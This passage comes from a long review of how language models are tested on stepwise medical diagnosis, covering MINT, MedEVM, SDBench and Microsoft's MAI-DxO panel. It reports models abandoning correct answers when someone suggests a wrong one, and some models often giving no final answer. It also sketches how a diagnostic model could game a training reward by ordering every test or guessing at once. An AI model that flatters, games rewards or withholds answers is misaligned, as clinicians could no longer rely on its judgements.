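Fang and colleagues used many such questions in MINT, the benchmark whose four categories of information appeared in the first section. Its 1,035 cases consist of 600 from MedQA, 174 from MedMCQA, 199 on skin diseases and 62 from MedBullets, a set on which models do less well. The language model Qwen3-32B cut the cases into labelled pieces and reworded the pieces as full sentences. The average case has about nine turns. The pieces keep the order of the original text, so test results usually come late.

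Splitting a case into pieces could lose information, so the researchers rejoined the pieces and gave them to the models as a single text. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, but some scores on the smaller sets changed more. Med42-8B, a model trained for medicine, dropped from 61.3% to 51.6% on MedBullets, a difference of only six cases. The results suggest that models can still find the answer in the pieces, but they don't show that every detail survived or that the labels are right.

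Eleven models then worked through the cases in two ways. In the question-first version, the model received the question and answer options before any information about the patient. After each new piece, it could wait, answer or change an earlier answer, with instructions to wait if it did not have enough information. In the question-last version, the model received the same pieces in the same order but saw the question only at the end.

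### First answers and final answers

GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had these results on the MedQA cases.

| What GPT-5-mini saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| The whole case at once | 95.5% |
| All the pieces, joined together | 95.0% |
| Question first: its first answer | 76.5% |
| Question first: its final answer | 94.8% |
| Question last | 95.0% |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 76.5% on its first answer to 94.8% on its final answer, nearly matching its score on whole cases. It changed a wrong first answer to the right one in 20.0% of cases and a right first answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. It therefore corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers and spoiled only about 2% of its right ones.

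A model might diagnose the breathless woman with heart failure after reading about her breathlessness and medical history, then switch to pulmonary embolism after reading about her calf. MINT would record that the first answer was wrong and the final one was right.

The other commercial models also corrected about ten wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. Weaker models did not always improve. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, lost more right answers than it gained, and its accuracy fell from 36.2% to 29.8%. The cases also favour correction, because exam writers choose findings that point to the right answer.

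Fang and colleagues describe the early answers as "diagnostic impatience". But a model loses nothing by answering early in this test, because it can change its answer and still receives the remaining findings. Doctors form early hypotheses too. The models gave a confidence level with each reply, but tentative and firm answers count equally in the accuracy figures. An early wrong answer becomes dangerous when someone acts on it or stops investigating, and neither can happen in MINT's question-first version.

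Waiting has a cost too. The table gives results for five of the models on cases with nine turns.

| Model | Average turn of first answer | No final answer | First answer correct | Whole case correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B (Google, 2025) | 7.2 | 46.7% | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) | 6.5 | 22.0% | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | 4.1 | 2.2% | 82.0% | 96.1% |
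| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | 3.7 | 1.6% | 80.4% | 96.1% |
| Med42-70B (2024) | 1.0 | 0% | 40.7% | 90.7% |

The models that waited longest lost the least accuracy on their first answers, but they often reached the end of a case without answering. On MedQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no final answer in 21.7% of cases. Its final accuracy of 93.2% appears to exclude those cases. Counting them as wrong would lower it to about 73%, compared with about 94% for GPT-5-mini. A hospital would have to choose between a model that sometimes gives no answer and one that answers early and then corrects itself.

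Med42-70B was an extreme case, answering 99.9% of the time when it had seen only the question and the options, before it had any information about the patient. Its first answers on MedQA were right 38.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the options themselves contain some information about the answer. Med42-70B also had the largest gain that Fang and colleagues report from asking the question last. On one set of skin cases, its accuracy was 29.3% at the first answer and 91.9% when it saw the question last, a gain of 62.6 points. For GPT-5-mini on MedQA, the gain was 18.5 points.

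Another main result is that GPT-5-mini gave over 55% of its answers within the first two turns, in versions of the cases with 4 to 16 turns. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.7 in the table, unless the two counts treat the opening question differently. The number of turns made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5-mini's first answers on MedQA were right 81% of the time with four turns and 76 to 78% with eight, twelve or sixteen.

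### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of information prompt an answer more than others. In ten-turn cases, they moved the laboratory results to turn 2, 5 or 10. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. Early results had the strongest effect for diseases that doctors diagnose largely from laboratory tests, such as hormone disorders and infections. GPT-5-mini answered as soon as it received them in 88.0% of those cases, compared with 45.5% for other diseases.

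If the breathless woman's case began with a high result on BNP, a blood test for heart failure, a model might answer "heart failure" before it received the details about her hip and calf. This might be because written cases usually put test results near the end, so a model may have learned to give a diagnosis soon after them.

The drop from 75.0% to 8.3% exaggerates the effect. By turn 10, GPT-5-mini had already answered most cases, so the laboratory results could trigger few new answers. The sample also seems small. The three percentages match 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36, although 249 of the MedQA cases had laboratory results.

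Moving the laboratory results had little effect on the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's first answer, which was right in 76.8% of cases with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late ones. Fang and colleagues write that saving such information for later turns prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%, but that number matches a different comparison in their appendix. With the laboratory results late, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.1% on its first answer when it saw the question first and 92.4% when it saw the question last, a difference of 23.3 points. The drop therefore seems to come from the timing of the question. The experiment is good evidence that early laboratory results change when GPT-5-mini answers, but it provides only weak evidence that they make its answers worse.

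MINT gives models a list of possible answers, so it can't test whether they would suggest pulmonary embolism without seeing it listed, which may be the hardest part of the breathless woman's case. Asking the question last is also impractical with real patients, because doctors usually want help before all the findings are in. Fang and colleagues describe this approach as a way to analyse models, not to use them.

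### Failing at early lists and still beating doctors

At the start of a case, a doctor needs a list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, more than a single answer. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on such lists, using 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The models, released between early 2024 and late 2025, included Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models read each case in stages and answered questions along the way about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment.

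HealthDay (2026) reports that every model in a study led by the hospital group Mass General Brigham failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis, but fewer than 40% of those on final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

The models had to select every answer that applied, and they failed a question if they missed any correct option or chose any incorrect one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail about 80% of such questions.

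Average accuracy across all the questions was between 81% and 90%, which suggests that near misses earned partial credit. On this measure, the models still scored about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but a milder one than an 80% failure rate suggests. Partial credit may also explain how final diagnoses could be over 90% correct even though a failure rate below 40% guarantees only that more than 60% were fully right.

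Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate alone can't establish this, because a model also fails if its list is too long. The researchers switched off optional reasoning settings, which let a model work through a problem before replying, so some models may have done worse than they could have. No doctors answered the questions, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with doctors.

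They also combined each model's accuracy on the five types of question into a new score, by plotting each accuracy as one corner of a five-sided shape and measuring the shape's area. Grok 4 scored highest at 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash lowest at 0.64. These scores are more spread out than plain accuracy, partly because the area grows with the square of accuracy. A model with 80% on every type would score 0.64, and one with 88% would score 0.77. The models rank in almost the same order on the new score as on plain accuracy.

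*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared the model o1 with two experienced hospital doctors, using the records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and the doctors read what was known at three points and listed possible diagnoses each time. The model did better. The table gives the share of lists that included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

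| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues say that o1's lead was widest at triage, where the least information was available. That was true against the first doctor, whom o1 led by 11.8 points at triage. Against the second, its lead was slightly wider after the emergency doctor's assessment (19.8 points) than at triage (17.1 points). By admission, o1 led the first doctor by less than three points, a difference of two patients.

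According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), o1 and the doctors could read the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis at triage, as well as the complaint and vital signs. The later records included the emergency doctor's reasoning and then the admitting team's assessment and plan. So some of the improvement between stages may come from reading other doctors' conclusions. A nurse's suggestion of heart failure might also have influenced both o1 and the doctors.

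o1 was also among the models that Rao and colleagues tested. If HealthDay's figure is right, the same model that beat two doctors at triage failed over 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis. The main reason is probably the scoring. Suppose the correct list for the breathless woman contains heart failure, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, and a model offers embolism, heart failure and asthma. Under Rao's rules it fails, because it left out pneumonia and added asthma. Under Brodeur's rules it succeeds, because her final diagnosis is an embolism and the list of up to five includes it. The doctors in Boston might have failed Rao's questions just as often.

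Brodeur and colleagues also tested the early lists of o1-preview, a version of o1 from September 2024, on 20 teaching cases. They measured the share of dangerous, must-not-miss diagnoses that it listed at triage. The median was 92%, not significantly better than doctors managed. This measure is closer to what matters for the breathless woman, because leaving out an embolism could kill her, while adding asthma would do little harm.

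The choice of cases also matters. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) gave four Chinese models 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The models, which were versions available in early 2025, first listed three diagnoses from the history, then gave a final diagnosis after receiving the examination and test results.

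| Correct diagnosis | COPD: first choice | COPD: final | Polychondritis: first choice | Polychondritis: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

Later findings could add little to the models' accuracy on COPD, but they more than doubled the accuracy of all four models on polychondritis. Early answers would therefore look safe in a test made up of common diseases and risky in a test made up of rare ones. The COPD figures overstate the models' ability, though, because every patient in that group had COPD. The study included no similar patients with other diseases, so a model that diagnosed COPD in every breathless older smoker would score well.

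The most common error with polychondritis, accounting for 21 of 61 errors, was ignoring negative findings, such as a normal test result that counted against the model's diagnosis. More information does not help if the model overlooks the findings that don't fit. The cases did not include patients with other significant illnesses, so someone with both heart failure and an embolism would not have qualified.

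### When someone suggests a wrong answer

So far, the models have mostly changed their answers for the better when given new findings about the patient. In conversation, they also receive other people's ideas. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) released the answer options in stages instead of the findings. The model was given the whole case and chose between the right answer and one wrong one. It was then given more wrong answers one at a time, and could keep its answer or switch after each.

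Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and the 17 models did much better on the first step alone. But each new suggestion gave them another chance to err. A model that rejects a wrong suggestion 95% of the time has an 86% chance of rejecting three in a row. By the end, 14 of the 17 models scored lower on MedQA than when they had seen all the options at once. The average drop across all 17 was 16.4 points.

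The newest model did much better than the average. On difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA, GPT-5.2, tested in January 2026, lost 2.3 points, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost 16.8. Size alone did not prevent large losses, since Qwen3-32B lost between 40 and 60 points, depending on the question set.

Models were worse at sticking with "none of the above". In another version of the test, Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, so the correct response was to reject every suggestion. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 scored 29.5 points lower when the suggestions came one by one, and GPT-4o scored 50 points lower. When the researchers offered the right answer after a model had correctly chosen "none of the above", many models switched to it about as often as they switched to a wrong one, so a switch did not indicate that the new suggestion was better.

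This seems to conflict with MINT, where GPT-5-mini abandoned a right answer in only 1.7% of cases. One difference is that MINT's later pieces contain evidence, most of which supports the right answer, while Guo's contain only a rival diagnosis. Guo's test also ends a case as a failure the first time the model switches away from the right answer, while in MINT the model can switch back.

After reading about the breathless woman's calf, a model might correctly diagnose an embolism. If the doctor then asked whether it could be pneumonia, the model's answer should stay the same, because nothing about the patient has changed. But the question might influence the model, as the clinician's answer influenced the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial when the clinician answered first.

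### When an answer is final

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEVM, a benchmark of 1,050 cases from published case reports, with an average of about 26 findings each and ten possible diagnoses. After each finding, the model either waits or gives a diagnosis. A diagnosis ends the case, so the model has no chance to correct an early mistake. The model also fails a case if it never gives a diagnosis.

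A model answered too soon if it gave a diagnosis before the findings had ruled out all nine wrong ones. Three other language models independently identified this point in each case, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, answered too soon in 99.1% of cases and was right 10.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. Larger and newer models answered too soon less often, but more of them waited too long or never answered.

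Seven of the models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before replying, and in this mode all seven answered too early in at least 94% of cases. Turning it on raised the rate of early answers from 36.6% to 94.1% for Qwen3.8-27B, which came out in August 2026, and lowered its accuracy on the cases it answered from 72.9% to 36.8%. In Rao's test, models built for reasoning did better than the others, but the questions came at fixed points, so a model did not have to decide when to answer.

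Feng and colleagues then blocked every answer before the marked point. This raised accuracy by 30 to 48 points on the cases that a model had originally answered early. The gain supports MINT's finding that models can often solve a case but answer at the wrong time. But no one can use this method with a real patient, because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient.

The marked point is also a demanding standard. Doctors often treat before they have ruled out every alternative, as the breathless woman's doctor might at a 37% probability of embolism. MedEVM would count a diagnosis of embolism at that stage as too early, even if it were correct. The test doesn't let a model recommend treatment while keeping the diagnosis open.

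Feng and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether order matters. They shuffled the findings that came before the marked point and left the rest alone. This changed the outcome in 29 to 53% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the model either gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two orders.

When a model was still waiting at the marked point in both orders, it had seen the same findings, and its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were usually similar between the two orders. Even then, it often ended with a different outcome. Some of this instability has little to do with the medical meaning of the order. In a separate test, the researchers added either a repeated finding or an irrelevant sentence, and the model's next reply differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4% of comparisons.

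Because an answer ends the case, order can also determine which findings the model sees. A model that reads about the woman's heart failure first might answer and never see the finding about her calf. A doctor who stops after a negative D-dimer misses it in the same way. In MINT, the model would still have received the calf finding.

The researchers also inserted misleading findings that favoured one of the wrong diagnoses. Strongly misleading findings lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than weakly misleading ones. Misleading findings shifted the models' beliefs towards the wrong diagnosis even when they arrived after the marked point, when earlier findings were supposed to have excluded it. Giving them some weight early on is reasonable, since a doctor would too.

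To improve the timing, Feng and colleagues built a system around the models to check each proposed diagnosis before submitting it. The system first searches a reference collection, made from other case reports, for findings that distinguish similar diseases. The model then proposes a diagnosis or waits. In a separate step, the same model reviews any proposal, quotes the patient findings that support it and identifies any gaps. The system submits the diagnosis only if it passes the review and the quotations match the case.

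Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points across five models. In a smaller test on 200 cases, removing the reference collection lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, and removing the review lowered it by 3.5 to 9. So some of the improvement came from extra medical information, not only from better timing.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, had the largest gain. Without the system, it gave no answer in 59.8% of cases and was right in 34.2%. With the system, it gave no answer in 8.4% and was right in 85.3%. Most of the improvement came from the model answering more often. Among the cases it answered, its accuracy rose from about 85% to 93%.

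## Testing AI that must ask for each finding

In the test by Feng and colleagues, a model chose when to answer, but the next finding arrived whether or not the model would have asked for it. In an information-seeking test, the model must also choose what to find out. The breathless woman's case might begin with only her age, heart failure and complaint, and the model would have to ask for the rest.

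This format can show when a model leaves out an important question or orders tests the patient doesn't need, which a staged test can't. A model can make either mistake and still reach the right diagnosis. If it never asks about the woman's legs, it might still order a CT scan of her lung arteries and find the clot, perhaps after a brain scan and forty blood tests she didn't need. To catch these mistakes, researchers have to record what the model asks for, or charge it for each test, as well as mark its final answer.

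Programs that choose the next step in a diagnosis are much older than language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) mentions one for kidney disease from 1968, and later ones for pathology and injuries. These programs used probabilities and decision theory, and some performed as well as experts in their field. But they needed detailed data from experts on how each finding relates to each disease, which was hard to collect, so the programs did not spread.

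### Hospital records in 2024 and 2026

Language models did badly at first. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the records of 2,400 real patients, each with one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. Each model read the patient's history, then asked for examination findings, laboratory results and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis. The models were open and built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

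Even with all the information, the best model diagnosed 73% of cases correctly, compared with 89% for doctors. The models did worse when they had to ask for each finding. They often failed to request the examinations and tests that guidelines recommend, and they misread laboratory results. Giving them the same findings in a different order changed their accuracy. Some also did better when the researchers withheld part of the record, which should not happen if a model weighs evidence properly.

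Llama 2 is more than three years old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. Doctors did better than the Llama 2 models, but a newer system, MIRA, has done better than doctors. *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (冯, 2026) describes MIRA, which Jakob Kather and colleagues at Heidelberg University Hospital presented in *Nature* in June 2026. MIRA questions a patient simulator and then chooses from more than 85,000 options for tests and treatment. On more than 500 real emergency cases, its diagnoses were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six doctors from different specialties. The Llama 2 and MIRA studies used different patients and doctors, so the size of the change is uncertain. But picking useful tests from so many options is clearly something the Llama 2 models could not do.

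### How Microsoft's benchmark works

The best-known information-seeking test is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft posted it in June 2025, and *Science* published a later version on 22 October 2026.

SDBench contains 304 consecutive teaching cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses them because they are difficult and instructive. The final diagnoses range from COVID-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a hormone-producing tumour.

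Each case begins with an abstract of two or three sentences. One describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs. It also reports that imaging showed cloudy patches in his lungs and that red cells made up 56.9% of his blood, which is high. So the model sometimes starts with test results as well as a complaint. In this case, someone had already chosen the first tests, and the writer of the abstract had selected two of the results.

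Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, criticised older tests for presenting cases too neatly. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said in a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Cases in SDBench still come with a summary, but a much shorter one.

After reading the abstract, the model can ask questions about the history or examination, order tests, or give a diagnosis, which ends the case. It has to name each test, so it can order a complete blood count but not "blood work".

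A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the gatekeeper. It has the full case report, including the diagnosis, and answers each request with what a doctor could have learned from that question or test. It does not interpret results or give hints. In response to a request to examine the breathless woman's legs, it would describe the swollen, tender calf but wouldn't mention a clot. It replies in clinical language, so the exchange is closer to looking things up in a medical record than to talking with a patient.

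Doctors and models often asked for findings that the published case didn't mention. At first, the gatekeeper told them that the result was not available. This unintentionally hinted that they were on the wrong track and discouraged sensible approaches that the original doctors hadn't taken. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fit the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

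A panel of doctors checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, including some that were invented. They flagged eight as possible problems but agreed that none of them revealed the diagnosis.

Invented results could still fit the diagnosis too well. Suppose a model orders a D-dimer for the breathless woman and her case report doesn't include one. The gatekeeper has been given her diagnosis, an embolism, so it will probably return a high value. Some real patients with an embolism test negative, but a gatekeeper that always gives the most likely result would never return a negative for her. The model would then get misleading results less often than doctors in a hospital do.

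### Marking the diagnosis and pricing the tests

A third language model, OpenAI's o3, acts as the judge and scores the diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. The examples in the table are invented and assume that the published diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism from a clot in a leg vein.

| Score | Meaning | Example for the breathless woman |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it | Pulmonary embolism from a clot in the left calf |
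| 4 | The right disease, with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong | Pulmonary embolism |
| 3 | The right general category with a major error, or an unrelated diagnosis added | Pulmonary embolism and pneumonia |
| 2 | Only superficial features in common | Respiratory failure |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Panic attack |

Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct because the patient's treatment would stay much the same. This rule is stricter than the one Brodeur and colleagues used, because the model must give a single answer instead of a list.

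Using o3 as the judge could be a problem, since o3 also produced many of the diagnoses. To check, Microsoft's doctors marked 112 diagnoses themselves, half from the researchers' most accurate AI system and half from doctors. Their marks differed from o3's on only five, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the scores.

SDBench also adds up what each diagnosis would cost in the United States. A language model translates each test order into standard billing codes, and the prices come from a list that a large American health system published in 2023. A doctor's visit costs $300, however many questions the model asks or examination findings it requests. The visit ends when the model orders a test.

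These rules make it cheap to ask many questions before testing. A model that asks 40 questions in a row is charged $300, while one that asks two, orders a test and then asks two more is charged $600 plus the price of the test. Forty questions would tire a real patient and require a long appointment, but the rules do give a model good reason to check the breathless woman's legs before it orders any tests.

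Nori and colleagues use money to measure other burdens too, such as discomfort and delay. They acknowledge that this measure is rough and that prices vary between places. But the benchmark applies the same prices to every doctor and model, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

### A simulated panel of doctors

Along with the benchmark, the team built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of instructions for one language model to play five doctors who discuss the case before each step.

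- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out findings that don't fit, and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would be just as informative, and can veto expensive ones that would add little.
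- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis. In some versions, it also sees the tests' estimated cost and can cancel them. Most of this will be familiar to doctors and decision theorists. Dr. Test-Chooser estimates the value of information, and Dr. Challenger's job resembles deliberate reflection.

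In one published case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated by drinking hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3's working diagnosis was antibiotic poisoning. The model ordered several expensive tests, including a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

In the first round, the panel's Dr. Hypothesis pointed out that the timing made it necessary to consider poisons inside the hospital. Before ordering any tests, the panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, and the answer was yes. It then ordered a blood test for toxic alcohols, which showed raised acetone, and gave the right diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

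The saving came from having the right hypothesis early, as it did for the doctors Barrows and Elstein observed. No standard list of questions includes one about hand sanitiser. But the gatekeeper also gave a truthful answer the first time, and a real patient in alcohol withdrawal might have been too confused or embarrassed to do so.

### Accuracy and cost in 2025

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors typed their questions and test orders to the same gatekeeper. The table gives the main results from the 2025 version.

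| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels at once | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With no budget set, the panel cut o3's spending by 40% but raised its accuracy by only 3.3 points, or about ten of the 304 cases, a gain that could be due to chance. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, and the weaker models gained most. Replacing GPT-4o with o3, with no panel for either, had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 29 points.

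Weaker models sometimes spent less because they considered too few diagnoses and never ordered the tests that would have checked for the right one. A low bill can therefore mean that a model chose its tests carefully or that it stopped considering diagnoses too soon, and only its accuracy can show which.

The last few points of accuracy are expensive. Running several panels at once costs $4,788 more per case than running the panel with a budget and produces 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, or about $85,500 for each extra correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying to diagnose a treatable cancer but not a condition that will clear up by itself. The cost includes every test that any panel ordered, so a real patient would have to go through all of them.

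### The version in *Science*

In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues did not let the doctors use search engines, language models or any other online medical information. They explained that the journal's cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Doctors don't usually work without these resources, and the restriction probably lowered their scores.

The *Science* version includes doctors who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that these doctors were right in 36% of the journal's cases, compared with 22% for doctors without references and 83% for the orchestrator. References therefore reduced the orchestrator's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. Microsoft claimed in 2025 that the orchestrator was four times as accurate as doctors, but it was a little over twice as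 accurate as doctors who had references.

The new version also has a second set of cases, from a large database of emergency admissions, which are more typical of hospital work. The gap is smaller here, with the orchestrator right in 80% of cases and doctors in 47%. As one would expect, the doctors did better on these than on the journal's cases, but the orchestrator did slightly worse. Nori, Daswani and colleagues write in *SDBench* that the emergency cases resemble discharge summaries, which are often brief. This may partly explain the orchestrator's lower score, because the gatekeeper would have fewer real findings to report and would have to invent more.

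The researchers tried models from several companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The same article attributes the improvement largely to the underlying models and partly to the panel. The panel's contribution was limited on emergency cases, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026). The results are therefore stronger evidence that a current language model can work through a case by asking for findings than that it needs a panel of five simulated doctors to do so.

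A cheaper setting of the orchestrator scored 81% on the journal's cases, but news reports differ on its cost. EconoTimes says it cost less than half as much as comparison systems, while 凤凰网 says the orchestrator costs a half or a third as much as doctors. EconoTimes's account is closer to the 2025 results, in which the version with a budget cost 69% less than o3 alone but only 19% less than the doctors.

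### How fair the comparison is

Patients with diseases this unusual would normally see one or more specialists. The doctors in the study were generalists working alone, so their score of 36% does not show how well a hospital would have done. Nori and colleagues agree that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a range of cases. They ask whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or with a team of generalists and specialists, but they have not tested a team.

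The generalists may also have had less reason to be thorough than they would with a patient. In 2025, the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and the generalists spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They asked 6.6 questions per case and ordered 7.2 tests, although questions were almost free. Having to type may have discouraged them from asking more, since a doctor can ask a patient a dozen questions in two minutes in person. A language model can produce a long list of questions without that effort.

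In the 2025 version, the doctors also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI systems did somewhat better on those 56 than on the full set, so comparing both groups on the same 56 cases would have widened the gap. The researchers kept these cases aside until they had finished designing the orchestrator, and most were published after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the result.

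A more serious limit is that none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A model that rates a rare disease as likely in every patient would do well on these cases, but in a clinic it would send many healthy people for scans, and some would get false alarms. Nori and colleagues say they couldn't measure false positives and don't know whether the orchestrator's gains carry over to everyday conditions. The emergency cases partly make up for this, but people who need admission are also mostly ill.

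Everything in SDBench is text. A model that requests a chest X-ray receives a description of it, and one that asks about the woman's legs is told that a calf is swollen. Expecting heart failure can't make the model misread the legs in the way that LeBlanc's participants misread photographs. The doctors received text too, so they lost any advantage they might have had from looking at the patient.

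Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the orchestrator, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. The Express Tribune reports that the study will test triage in emergency waiting rooms. If so, it should include many people with minor complaints, which would show how often the system suspects serious disease in patients who don't have it.

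### Mistakes that newer models still make

Better models still fix on an early idea. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells a case from the *Science* paper in which a patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease, ordered one test after another and finally diagnosed a mixture of causes. With the panel, the model linked the gums and teeth to the patient's gastric bypass, an operation that changes the route of food through the gut, and to the fact that the patient rarely ate fruit. It proposed scurvy, which a blood test for vitamin C confirmed.

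GPT-5 certainly has knowledge of scurvy, but it failed to apply it to the patient. A test that gave the full case at the start might have hidden this problem, because it would have listed the diet and the operation along with the bleeding gums.

In 2025, VivaBench, a benchmark modelled on oral medical exams, found similar problems using more than a thousand written cases. Models did well when they received a full description of the patient and much worse when they had to gather the findings themselves. They held on to their first hypothesis, ordered unsuitable tests, stopped too early and failed to check for dangerous conditions. A model that made this last mistake with the breathless woman would treat her heart failure without considering a clot.

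Excess testing is the easiest of these mistakes to measure and seems the easiest to reduce. o3 alone spent more than two and a half times as much per case as the doctors, while the panel with a budget spent less than the doctors without losing accuracy. Tighter budgets did reduce accuracy, because the model began to skip tests it needed.

Stopping too soon is harder to correct with instructions. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B was more likely to do it when it wrote out its reasoning. SDBench measures the problem less directly because it doesn't mark the point at which the evidence becomes sufficient. A model that guesses correctly after two questions gets full credit and is charged little.

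The orchestrator changes only a model's instructions, but developers can also train a model to ask for findings. *DxDirector* presents a language model meant to lead the whole diagnostic process, starting from a vague complaint. Earlier medical models mostly acted as tools for a doctor who was already in charge. Developers have to choose the reward in such training carefully. If a model is rewarded only for the right diagnosis, ordering every test is its safest strategy, but it will learn to guess if the penalty for each test is too large.

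Suppose a model gets 100 points for diagnosing the breathless woman correctly, loses 10 for an unnecessary scan, and loses none for looking at her legs. If it trains on many patients like her, it should learn to look at the legs first, provided the training cases also include breathless patients whose legs are normal and whose heart failure really has got worse. Otherwise it can earn the same 100 points by answering "pulmonary embolism" immediately.

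## Testing AI on histories told by patients

The gatekeeper in Microsoft's benchmark answers in clinical language from a complete case report, whereas patients have no report to consult. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that patients often misunderstand questions, forget what happened or struggle to describe it.

The breathless woman might start with how badly she slept, say that she has been "puffed" since the weekend, and only later mention her heart. She might leave out her new hip because she sees no connection with her breathing, and blame her sore leg on the exercises she has done since the operation. Someone who writes up her case as a vignette changes "puffed" to "breathless", puts the events in order and includes the operation. An AI that reads the vignette starts after a person has done part of the diagnostic work. The history suggests the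 right diagnosis for most patients, so losing a detail while taking it can do serious harm.

Testing an unproven system on real patients could harm them, and *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) points out that privacy makes real consultations hard to obtain. Most researchers therefore use a stand-in, such as a trained actor, a volunteer with a written scenario or a patient simulator. Actors are realistic but expensive to recruit and train.

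### GPT-4 and a simulated patient

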